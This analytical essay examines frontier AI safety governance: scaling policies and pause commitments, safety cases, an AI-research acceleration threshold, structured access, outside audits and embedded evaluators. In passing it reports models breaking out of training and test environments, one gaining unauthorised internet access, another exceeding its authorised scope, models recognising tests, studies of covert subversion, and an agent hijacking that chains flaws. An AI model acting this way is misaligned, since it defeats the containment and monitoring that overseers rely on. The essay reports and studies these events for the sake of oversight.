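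Even precise rules were hard to follow. After its policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin for further scaling that the policy mentioned, because Anthropic could not confidently predict such a margin. This was a more serious lapse than the short delay, because the margin was supposed to provide early warning. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal danger and extended the interval between tests to six months.

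### Anthropic's promise to pause

In October 2024 Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral promise to stop if it lacked those safeguards.

Anthropic's explanation was the competition problem that coordinated pausing is meant to solve. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic had also hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but it never did. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and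 the lack of effective regulation.

Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which assess the danger from Anthropic's models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals. One goal was to build an internal method that could find ways around the company's chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. That work is useful, but a goal is weaker than a condition, because Anthropic could meet every goal and still train a model that its safeguards couldn't handle.

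In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which is true of any company and doesn't answer the criticism. In October, Nathan Calvin included the policy change in a list of complaints, and Amodei responded by citing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model and aggressively filtering biology requests. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepted that the costs were substantial but thought other considerations had forced some of those decisions.

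Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but the company could have raised it in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026 the promise was much closer to having consequences. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". The timing doesn't prove a motive, but there was a smaller precedent. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and later that month the company applied the standard to a model for the first time.

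In April 2025, OpenAI made its rules depend on what its rivals released. Fortune reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Such a clause protects a careful company from losing customers when holding back would not reduce the risk, but it also lets the least careful company loosen the rules of every company that has one.

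### Decisions after tests and decisions after incidents

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of test results triggering a framework's rules. In early August 2026, a few days of internal evaluations showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. Based on these results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it designated Astra its first model at that level in *Path to Astra*. Two days later, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

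The threshold affected how OpenAI released Astra but didn't prevent the release. This is consistent with the 2025 rules, which All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition* quotes as requiring sufficient safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before deployment. Development and deployment therefore depend on whether the safeguards are sufficient, which OpenAI also judges.

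OpenAI cancelled the October public release of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour in internal tests. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. In November OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's capability thresholds did not require this decision, because none of its tracked categories measures whether a model respects limits. The decision comes closer than anything else in 2026 to the alignment check that Shevlane and colleagues wanted before release.

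| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts access to Astra's cyber capabilities (September) | Capability tests and expert judgement |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Alignment tests |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks (August) | The attack on Hugging Face and early test results for Astra |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks (August) | Break-ins by its models during tests |
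| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | A research model's unauthorised internet access |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names two separate causes of the company's August pause, the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework and introducing monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%.

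The September pause followed a single incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after cutting the training systems off from the internet and having teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. In explaining the restart, OpenAI described better containment but didn't claim that the model had become better behaved.

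Test results mostly affected what companies released, and companies stopped training only after incidents. Under the 2023 proposals, a worrying test result would have been enough reason to do either. Several of the incidents happened during capability tests, so the two overlap, but the companies reacted to the break-ins rather than the scores. A break-in is much harder to dismiss than a score near a threshold, and it has victims who may complain. Pausing training also leaves computers idle, while a company that restricts a release still has a product to sell.

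### Safety cases and risk reports

A threshold rule works best when a test can clearly show whether a model has crossed the threshold. As that became harder to show, companies began to write longer arguments about their models' risks. Anthropic's early-2026 policy required an "affirmative case" for any model that crossed its AI research threshold. The case had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them. Anthropic did not think Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, but it published a report on the model's sabotage risk because it didn't want to rely only on assessments that had become more subjective than it liked.

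In aviation and nuclear power, a document of this kind is called a safety case. It claims that a system is safe enough in a specified setting and gives evidence for the claim. A test that finds no dangerous capability can be part of a safety case, but the developer also has to explain why the test would have found one if it existed, and what would protect people if the test missed it. Barnett and Thiergart had already asked developers to justify the assumptions behind their tests.

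OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

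The proposal places the check earlier than most frameworks do, which makes sense after a year in which models caused harm before release. By November OpenAI had organised its reviews around three stages: research, use by employees, and outside release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). A model needs a safety review to advance. During research OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet count on the model's alignment. Alignment matters more later, when the model has wider access, so a mediocre alignment score might be tolerable in a sealed training environment but unacceptable in an agent that can use a customer's computer.

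Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a worked example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment which runs through a model's behaviour, and which nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports the second claim in four ways:

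- its experience with earlier models;
- experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment;
- an examination of the training these models actually received;
- its alignment assessment.

Only the last is an alignment evaluation in the 2023 sense. Further claims concern what would happen if the others were wrong. Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if pervasive misalignment went unnoticed.

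Suppose, for illustration, that "very unlikely" means a 2% chance that a model is misaligned in this way, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would work. The chance that the model is misaligned and the safeguards would fail is then 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8%. If the chance of misalignment is really 10%, the result rises to 4%. Readers can see from the argument that the estimate of misalignment matters most, and this estimate depends partly on tests that a model may recognise as tests. Anthropic also acknowledges that capabilities or propensities might change suddenly with scale.

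An obvious weakness of the format is that the company making the argument also wants to use the model. Anthropic's report included a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which is an interesting experiment but hardly an independent opinion. METR, an outside organization, examined part of the report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

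### The AI research threshold

The threshold concerns how much AI speeds up the development of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's latest policy sets two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than more computing power or other inputs, caused the acceleration. Doubling the productivity of Anthropic's researchers would not meet the threshold unless capabilities also improved twice as fast.

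Anthropic's estimates approached the threshold over the autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. That minimum is below a doubling but does not rule one out. After studying internal data and interviewing staff, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in early November. METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025 (with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

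The threshold falls in the middle of the interval from 1.3 to 3, so even assessors with unusually deep access couldn't tell whether Anthropic had reached it. The answer also depends on the comparison period and on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI was already making research 10% faster in the comparison period, a doubling since then is 2.2 times the rate without AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to only 1.6 times its old level. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

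Anthropic agreed within days, though on different grounds. On 9 November it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors, in an amendment to its prospectus, that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

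Acting on a forecast is in the spirit of the 2023 proposals, but it is very different from following a rule that begins "if the model can do X". No test of any one model triggered the determination, and a less candid company could have used the same evidence to justify waiting.

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment to be confident that its systems were safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees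 to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training. This was the only pause of the year that a developer attributed mainly to preparation.

Anthropic also began experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which projects qualify. The wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

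Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It finds one reason to believe that Anthropic moved the date. The company's October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. But a prospectus can't show whether the security and alignment work is good enough to justify starting in January. Somebody outside Anthropic would need to see the work to judge that.

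## Outside access and third-party audits

Outside testing is useful partly because developers have commercial interests and partly because their staff may share blind spots. Even a test they design in good faith can miss a danger that an outsider would have thought of. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted external experts to examine frontier models, especially before release. Shevlane and colleagues wanted access for researchers, who would choose their own questions, and for auditors, whose findings would inform decisions about training and deployment.

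Publishing a model's files would let anyone examine it, but the developer would lose control of it, so outsiders needed a way to study a model without having a copy.

### Structured access

In 2022, Shevlane had proposed a controlled interface that would let outsiders use a model without receiving a copy of it. He reasoned that a trained model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use, and he compared sharing only the tool to issuing a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

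The interface has to control who may use the model and for what purpose, and prevent users from altering or copying the model to get around those rules. Under its early rules for GPT-3, for example, OpenAI allowed uses it considered safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned spam. It judged more sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Because every request passed through its own computers, OpenAI could block users who broke the rules and change the rules later.

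Holding back part of the information is a much less precise way to control how people use a model. When Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. People couldn't use it unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use it however they liked. Shevlane also considered ways to protect models that run on a user's own machine, such as adding weights that ruin the model's performance if someone changes them. He thought this approach would always be difficult.

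He wanted researchers to have more access through the interface than ordinary customers. A researcher could write a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer could run it and send back the results. The developer could also give approved researchers deeper access if they promised not to share details that would help someone rebuild the model. He did not settle how closely researchers could examine the model, for instance at the level of single neurons, before they learned enough to copy it.

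For *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (2023), Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager interviewed researchers about the access their work required and found that commercial interfaces were too restrictive for much of it. Researchers wanted to see the probabilities a model gave to possible words, to fine-tune the model, and to compare it with versions that had not gone through safety training. Bucknall and Trager proposed separate interfaces for research.

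An obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies. Shevlane replied that publishing a model lets each user decide how to use it but gives them no say in how others do. He added that publication doesn't necessarily help people with less power, since an employee can't simply start using a surveillance system on the boss. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, including a minimum level for outside researchers. His reply is a good argument against assuming that open publication spreads power. But until someone outside the company sets the rules, the company being audited decides how much access its auditors get.

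### Governance, model and application audits

Mökander and colleagues defined auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an organisation's actions or properties, evaluating it, and reporting the result to those concerned. They proposed three audits for language models.

| Audit | What auditors examine | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, incentives and division of responsibility | A record of how the company builds its models and manages their risks |
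| Model | The model before release, including its performance, robustness, security and truthfulness | A report on the model's limits and suitable uses |
| Application | A product built on the model, including its legality and its effects on users over time | A report on how the product works and any harm it does |

The results of each audit are supposed to inform the others. For example, if a model audit finds that a model invents drug interactions, auditors of a pharmacy's chatbot built on that model know to test for this fault. If they find that the chatbot has misled customers and that the developer ignored the pharmacy's complaints, a governance audit should examine how the developer handles such reports.

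Tests for extreme risk belong in the model audit, while the governance audit checks whether a company keeps the promises in its safety framework. A good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other. A company could have a harmless model but careless procedures, which would become dangerous with the next model.

Mökander and colleagues concede that tests may not measure qualities such as truthfulness, that there was no established system of independent auditors, and that changes to the technology can't fix every social harm. They also leave aside who should conduct the audits and how to make companies act on the findings, two questions Raji and colleagues had already taken up.

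### Who may audit, and what they need to see

*Outsider Oversight* distinguishes auditors who work under an agreement with a company from outsiders who investigate without one. An auditor with an agreement can see internal records but depends on the company's goodwill. An outsider is freer to criticise, but usually has only public evidence and may face legal threats or lose access to the product. Raji and colleagues wanted legal protection for outsiders, and an oversight body that would accredit auditors and help them get access.

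According to Anderljung and colleagues, outside scrutiny is useful only if the examiners have relevant expertise, enough access to the model, and enough time and resources, and if somebody reports what they find. A shortage of any one of these can make the others useless.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examined the access condition in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish several levels.

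| Level | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black box | Send the model inputs and read its outputs |
| Grey box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible words |
| White box | Inspect the weights and internal activity, and retrain the model |
| Outside the box | Read documents, code, training data and the company's own test results |

White-box access lets an auditor search for dangerous inputs much more efficiently and retrain a model that refuses a task to see whether it is able to do it. Documents show the auditor where a fault is likely to be. The case for deeper access has strengthened since 2024 because outputs alone are less trustworthy when models recognise tests.

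Developers object that deep access could leak weights, trade secrets or information useful to attackers. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can inspect a model's internals through an interface or on the company's premises, under contracts that punish leaks. These measures protect fairly well against the theft of weights but are less effective for trade secrets, because auditors who go on to work with a rival still know the training methods they saw. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, companies and evaluators in 2026 discussed measures such as having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

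The security objection also has some basis. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. To limit the damage from leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and withholds information at the strictest level from most of its staff. Also in August 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests at two of its outside testers. An outside tester that receives a model with lowered safeguards needs containment about as good as the developer's, which is difficult for a small organisation to provide.

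### Testing by governments and non-profits

Governments got access by agreement with the companies. In 2024 OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next frontier model, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In 2025 the institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and continued testing it after release.

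According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have remotely controlled the systems the agent had access to in that session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The episode is a good reason to give testers time, because they would have reported the flaws as harmless if they had stopped after the first stage.

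The UK's AISI got deeper access. For its work on biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI gave it internal policies and versions of models with some protections removed, and let it see the reasoning of monitoring models, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The two organisations met weekly, and AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. This access went far beyond black-box testing. But both accounts come from OpenAI, which described the work after making fixes, and readers learned much more about the problems it had solved than about any that remained.

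Non-profits and private firms also tested models before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its outside testers included METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and that testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates. OpenAI says it has supported such testing since GPT-4. Early checkpoints give testers more time, but the results may not hold for the finished model.

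METR has done the most varied work. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models (METR's *Featured Research*). Its more recent projects went well beyond testing a finished model:

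- In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.
- In March 2026 it published the results of three weeks that one of its staff had spent attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. In October it published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.
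- For its Frontier Risk Report, METR tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and could read their raw chains of thought.

METR wrote a private report for each of four companies, according to a repost of its announcement in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no control over the rest of the text. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on this, rather than the companies themselves.

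METR (2026) also used its freedom to disagree in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's review was itself limited, because Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

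### The embedded-evaluator pledges

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. In Mökander and colleagues' terms, he was promising both a governance audit and a model audit. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. The White House accord at the end of the month also included independent evaluation but set no rules for conducting it.

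Negotiations soon turned to who would control the reports. On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, according to two people familiar with the talks who were cited in a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. Meanwhile, over 200 researchers had signed a letter in which evaluators demanded independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. These demands are close to the conditions Raji and colleagues drew from other industries four years earlier.

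Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluators' letter opposes other significant commercial dealings between an embedded evaluator and the company it assesses, so Accenture would probably not qualify.

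The agreement with METR is much stronger. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

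The independent evaluators at Anthropic can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or, normally, the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share them when the stakes justify it. Withholding the architecture could matter for safety, since GPT-6 Astra's architecture was one reason experts worried that people might no longer be able to follow a model's reasoning. Few organisations can do this work, so the same evaluators will keep serving several rivals, and each rival will have a reason to withhold information.

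Anthropic has created three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish their reviews, including unfavourable ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Anthropic may give it more access and freedom later.

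OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI promised "deep access" to internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators are well chosen, but the terms are much narrower than those of Anthropic's agreement with METR.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Time | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
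| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two public reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A first phase, with a second assessment still under discussion | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
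| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Continuing collaboration | Mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's project is the most interesting evaluation of the four. Apollo will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass the second check and still fail the other three, so this design addresses evaluation awareness better than another set of alignment scenarios would.

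OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. OpenAI can also redact evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule guards against publishing rumours, but an incident known only to a few employees might appear in the report as an unexplained gap.

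Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the projects but argued that they fall short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk to only some of its staff. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers made similar criticisms after OpenAI dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. The three researchers have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their main criticism.

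### Measured against the conditions of 2023

By late 2026 the leading evaluators had better access than most of the earlier proposals had asked for. Shevlane imagined researchers sending analysis programs to a developer, and Bucknall and Trager proposed special interfaces. METR's staff now work inside Anthropic and can ask its engineers questions. The small number of such evaluators is a bigger problem than any lack of expertise. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, tests OpenAI's models before release and investigates incidents at both companies, so an error in its methods could affect much of the outside evidence about the industry.

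Outside auditors' time and resources have improved unevenly. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which lets it refuse payment from the companies it assesses. Yet it and Redwood had planned to spend only two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The investigation grew to six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data. Under the original plan, they would have written their report from a less complete record.

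Evaluators' dependence on companies is most visible in reporting. The Indian Express reports that METR and Redwood stood by their findings on that attack, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Refusing payment doesn't remove this pressure, because evaluators can evaluate very little without access.

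Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a harsher case. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has answered part of this criticism by showing that it will contradict Anthropic. It rejected the company's reasoning in May, and in November it suggested that the company's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

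The objection that outside evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't send its examiners away, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. METR has access only as long as Anthropic allows it, and although it can publish a warning, it can't stop a training run.

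## The 2023 expert survey and the UK guidance

Outside audits had wide support well before any company gave evaluators office space and laptops. In Schuett and colleagues' spring 2023 survey, 50 of 51 experts agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should commission independent audits of powerful models before releasing them. That October, the British government included independent evaluation in its guidance on AI companies' safety policies. Neither document was binding, but researchers have since checked companies' practices against both.

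### What the experts agreed on

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 of them (55.4%) answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Each respondent rated statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or chose "I don't know". The 50 statements came from companies' current and planned practices, the research literature and discussions with colleagues. Twenty were optional and received only 36 to 39 answers each. The median respondent took 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50.

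The mean rating was 1.39. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. Agreement reached 98%, or 50 of the 51 respondents, for dangerous capability evaluations, risk assessments before deployment, third-party model audits, restrictions on how people may use a model, and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults. The one respondent who didn't agree on dangerous capability evaluations answered "I don't know".

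Respondents gave the least support to labs notifying one another before deploying powerful models (0.4). Of the 38 people who rated this statement, 16 agreed, 5 disagreed and 17 were neutral or didn't know, so the low score reflects indecision more than opposition. But 96% wanted labs to report accidents and near misses to governments and other labs. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, which led Anthropic to discover break-ins by its own models, was the kind of report respondents favoured.

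The second-lowest score (0.6) went to the idea that labs should avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing model. This counts against Anderljung and colleagues' proposal to limit such jumps.

Of the 51 respondents, 47 agreed that a lab should pause development if it detects "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, with a mean of 1.6. Lab staff averaged 1.4 and everyone else 1.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing two groups on 50 practices should produce two or three differences that pass the usual 5% test by chance alone. If the difference was real, lab staff, who would have to carry out the pause, may have been protecting their work or may have known more about the practical difficulties.

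### How much the agreement proves

About half the respondents (25) worked at AI labs. Schuett and colleagues report that lab staff agreed with the practices significantly more overall (a mean of 1.54) than respondents from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). The ratings for individual practices in the paper's appendix don't fit this result well, since they average roughly 1.42 for lab staff and 1.45 for academics across all 50 practices. So it would be unwise to conclude that people closer to the technology were more enthusiastic about controlling it.

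The respondents were also close to the proposals, so their wide support for dangerous capability evaluations was hardly surprising. Of the 33 who allowed Schuett and colleagues to name them, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, and none gave OpenAI as an affiliation. The 33 included Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the Shevlane paper.

Schuett and colleagues used a purposive sample, choosing people for their expertise and availability instead of at random. They admit that they probably favoured experts they already knew, and suggest that later surveys include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No calculation can correct for the people who weren't invited, but non-response is a smaller problem. Even if all 41 people who didn't answer had opposed third-party audits, 50 of the 92 invited, or 54%, would still have supported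 them.

The wording probably raised agreement further, as Schuett and colleagues suspected. They called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because others could work out the details of practices that already had broad support. For some practices, though, people disagree only about the details. In the Heron model example, the safety and product teams could both have strongly agreed that a lab should pause over "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities and still have argued about Heron. The statements also included no dates or costs, and respondents could endorse all 50 without choosing between them.

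The survey is still good evidence against a company's claim that audits or capability tests are a fringe demand, since people inside the leading companies endorsed them. It is not evidence that the practices work, and hardly anyone had tried some of them in 2023.

Respondents proposed 50 further practices. These included protecting whistleblowers, testing models during training while being ready to stop, and tracking how far models could automate AI research. Anthropic later based a threshold on the last of these.

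### From company practice to law

Schuett and colleagues wanted their survey to help turn voluntary practices into rules. They describe a simple model of how that happens:

1. Different companies experiment with ways of governing themselves.
2. Best practices emerge.
3. The best practices inform the work of standard-setting bodies.
4. Legislators write the standards into law.

The survey was mainly meant to help with step 2, although the steps often happen in parallel, according to the paper. The survey team held a workshop on 5 May 2023, where 21 participants discussed possible obstacles, including the lack of criteria for judging audits and capability tests, competition between labs, antitrust law, and the fear that a company's own risk findings could become evidence in a lawsuit against it.

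The model does not account for companies abandoning a practice before it becomes a standard, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Standard-setters who copy what companies do now would adopt the weaker version.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and can fine them for violating those frameworks. A company's own practices can therefore become legally binding without a common standard, and a company that promises little has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking.

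### The UK guidance

The British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, a few days before its AI summit at Bletchley Park. Leading AI companies released their own safety policies the same day, at the request of the Technology Secretary, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The guidance sets out nine processes:

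1. **Responsible capability scaling:** setting risk thresholds in advance and linking them to safeguards.
2. **Model evaluations and red teaming:** testing models throughout their life.
3. **Model reporting and information sharing:** telling governments, other companies and the public about models and their risks.
4. **Security controls:** protecting systems and model weights.
5. **Vulnerability reporting:** giving outsiders a way to report faults.
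6. **Identifiers of AI-generated material:** watermarks and similar methods.
7. **Research on AI risks.**
8. **Preventing and monitoring misuse.**
9. **Data input controls and audits:** checking training data for harmful or dangerous material.

The second to seventh policies come from voluntary commitments that leading companies made at the White House in July 2023. The UK Government added the other three. It stated that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and described the document as a potential menu for a very small number of organisations. The guidance's acknowledgements include the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Schuett and his co-authors worked, and the Alignment Research Center. The guidance is therefore weak evidence that anyone had arrived at the 2023 proposals independently, and better evidence that the proposals had reached government.

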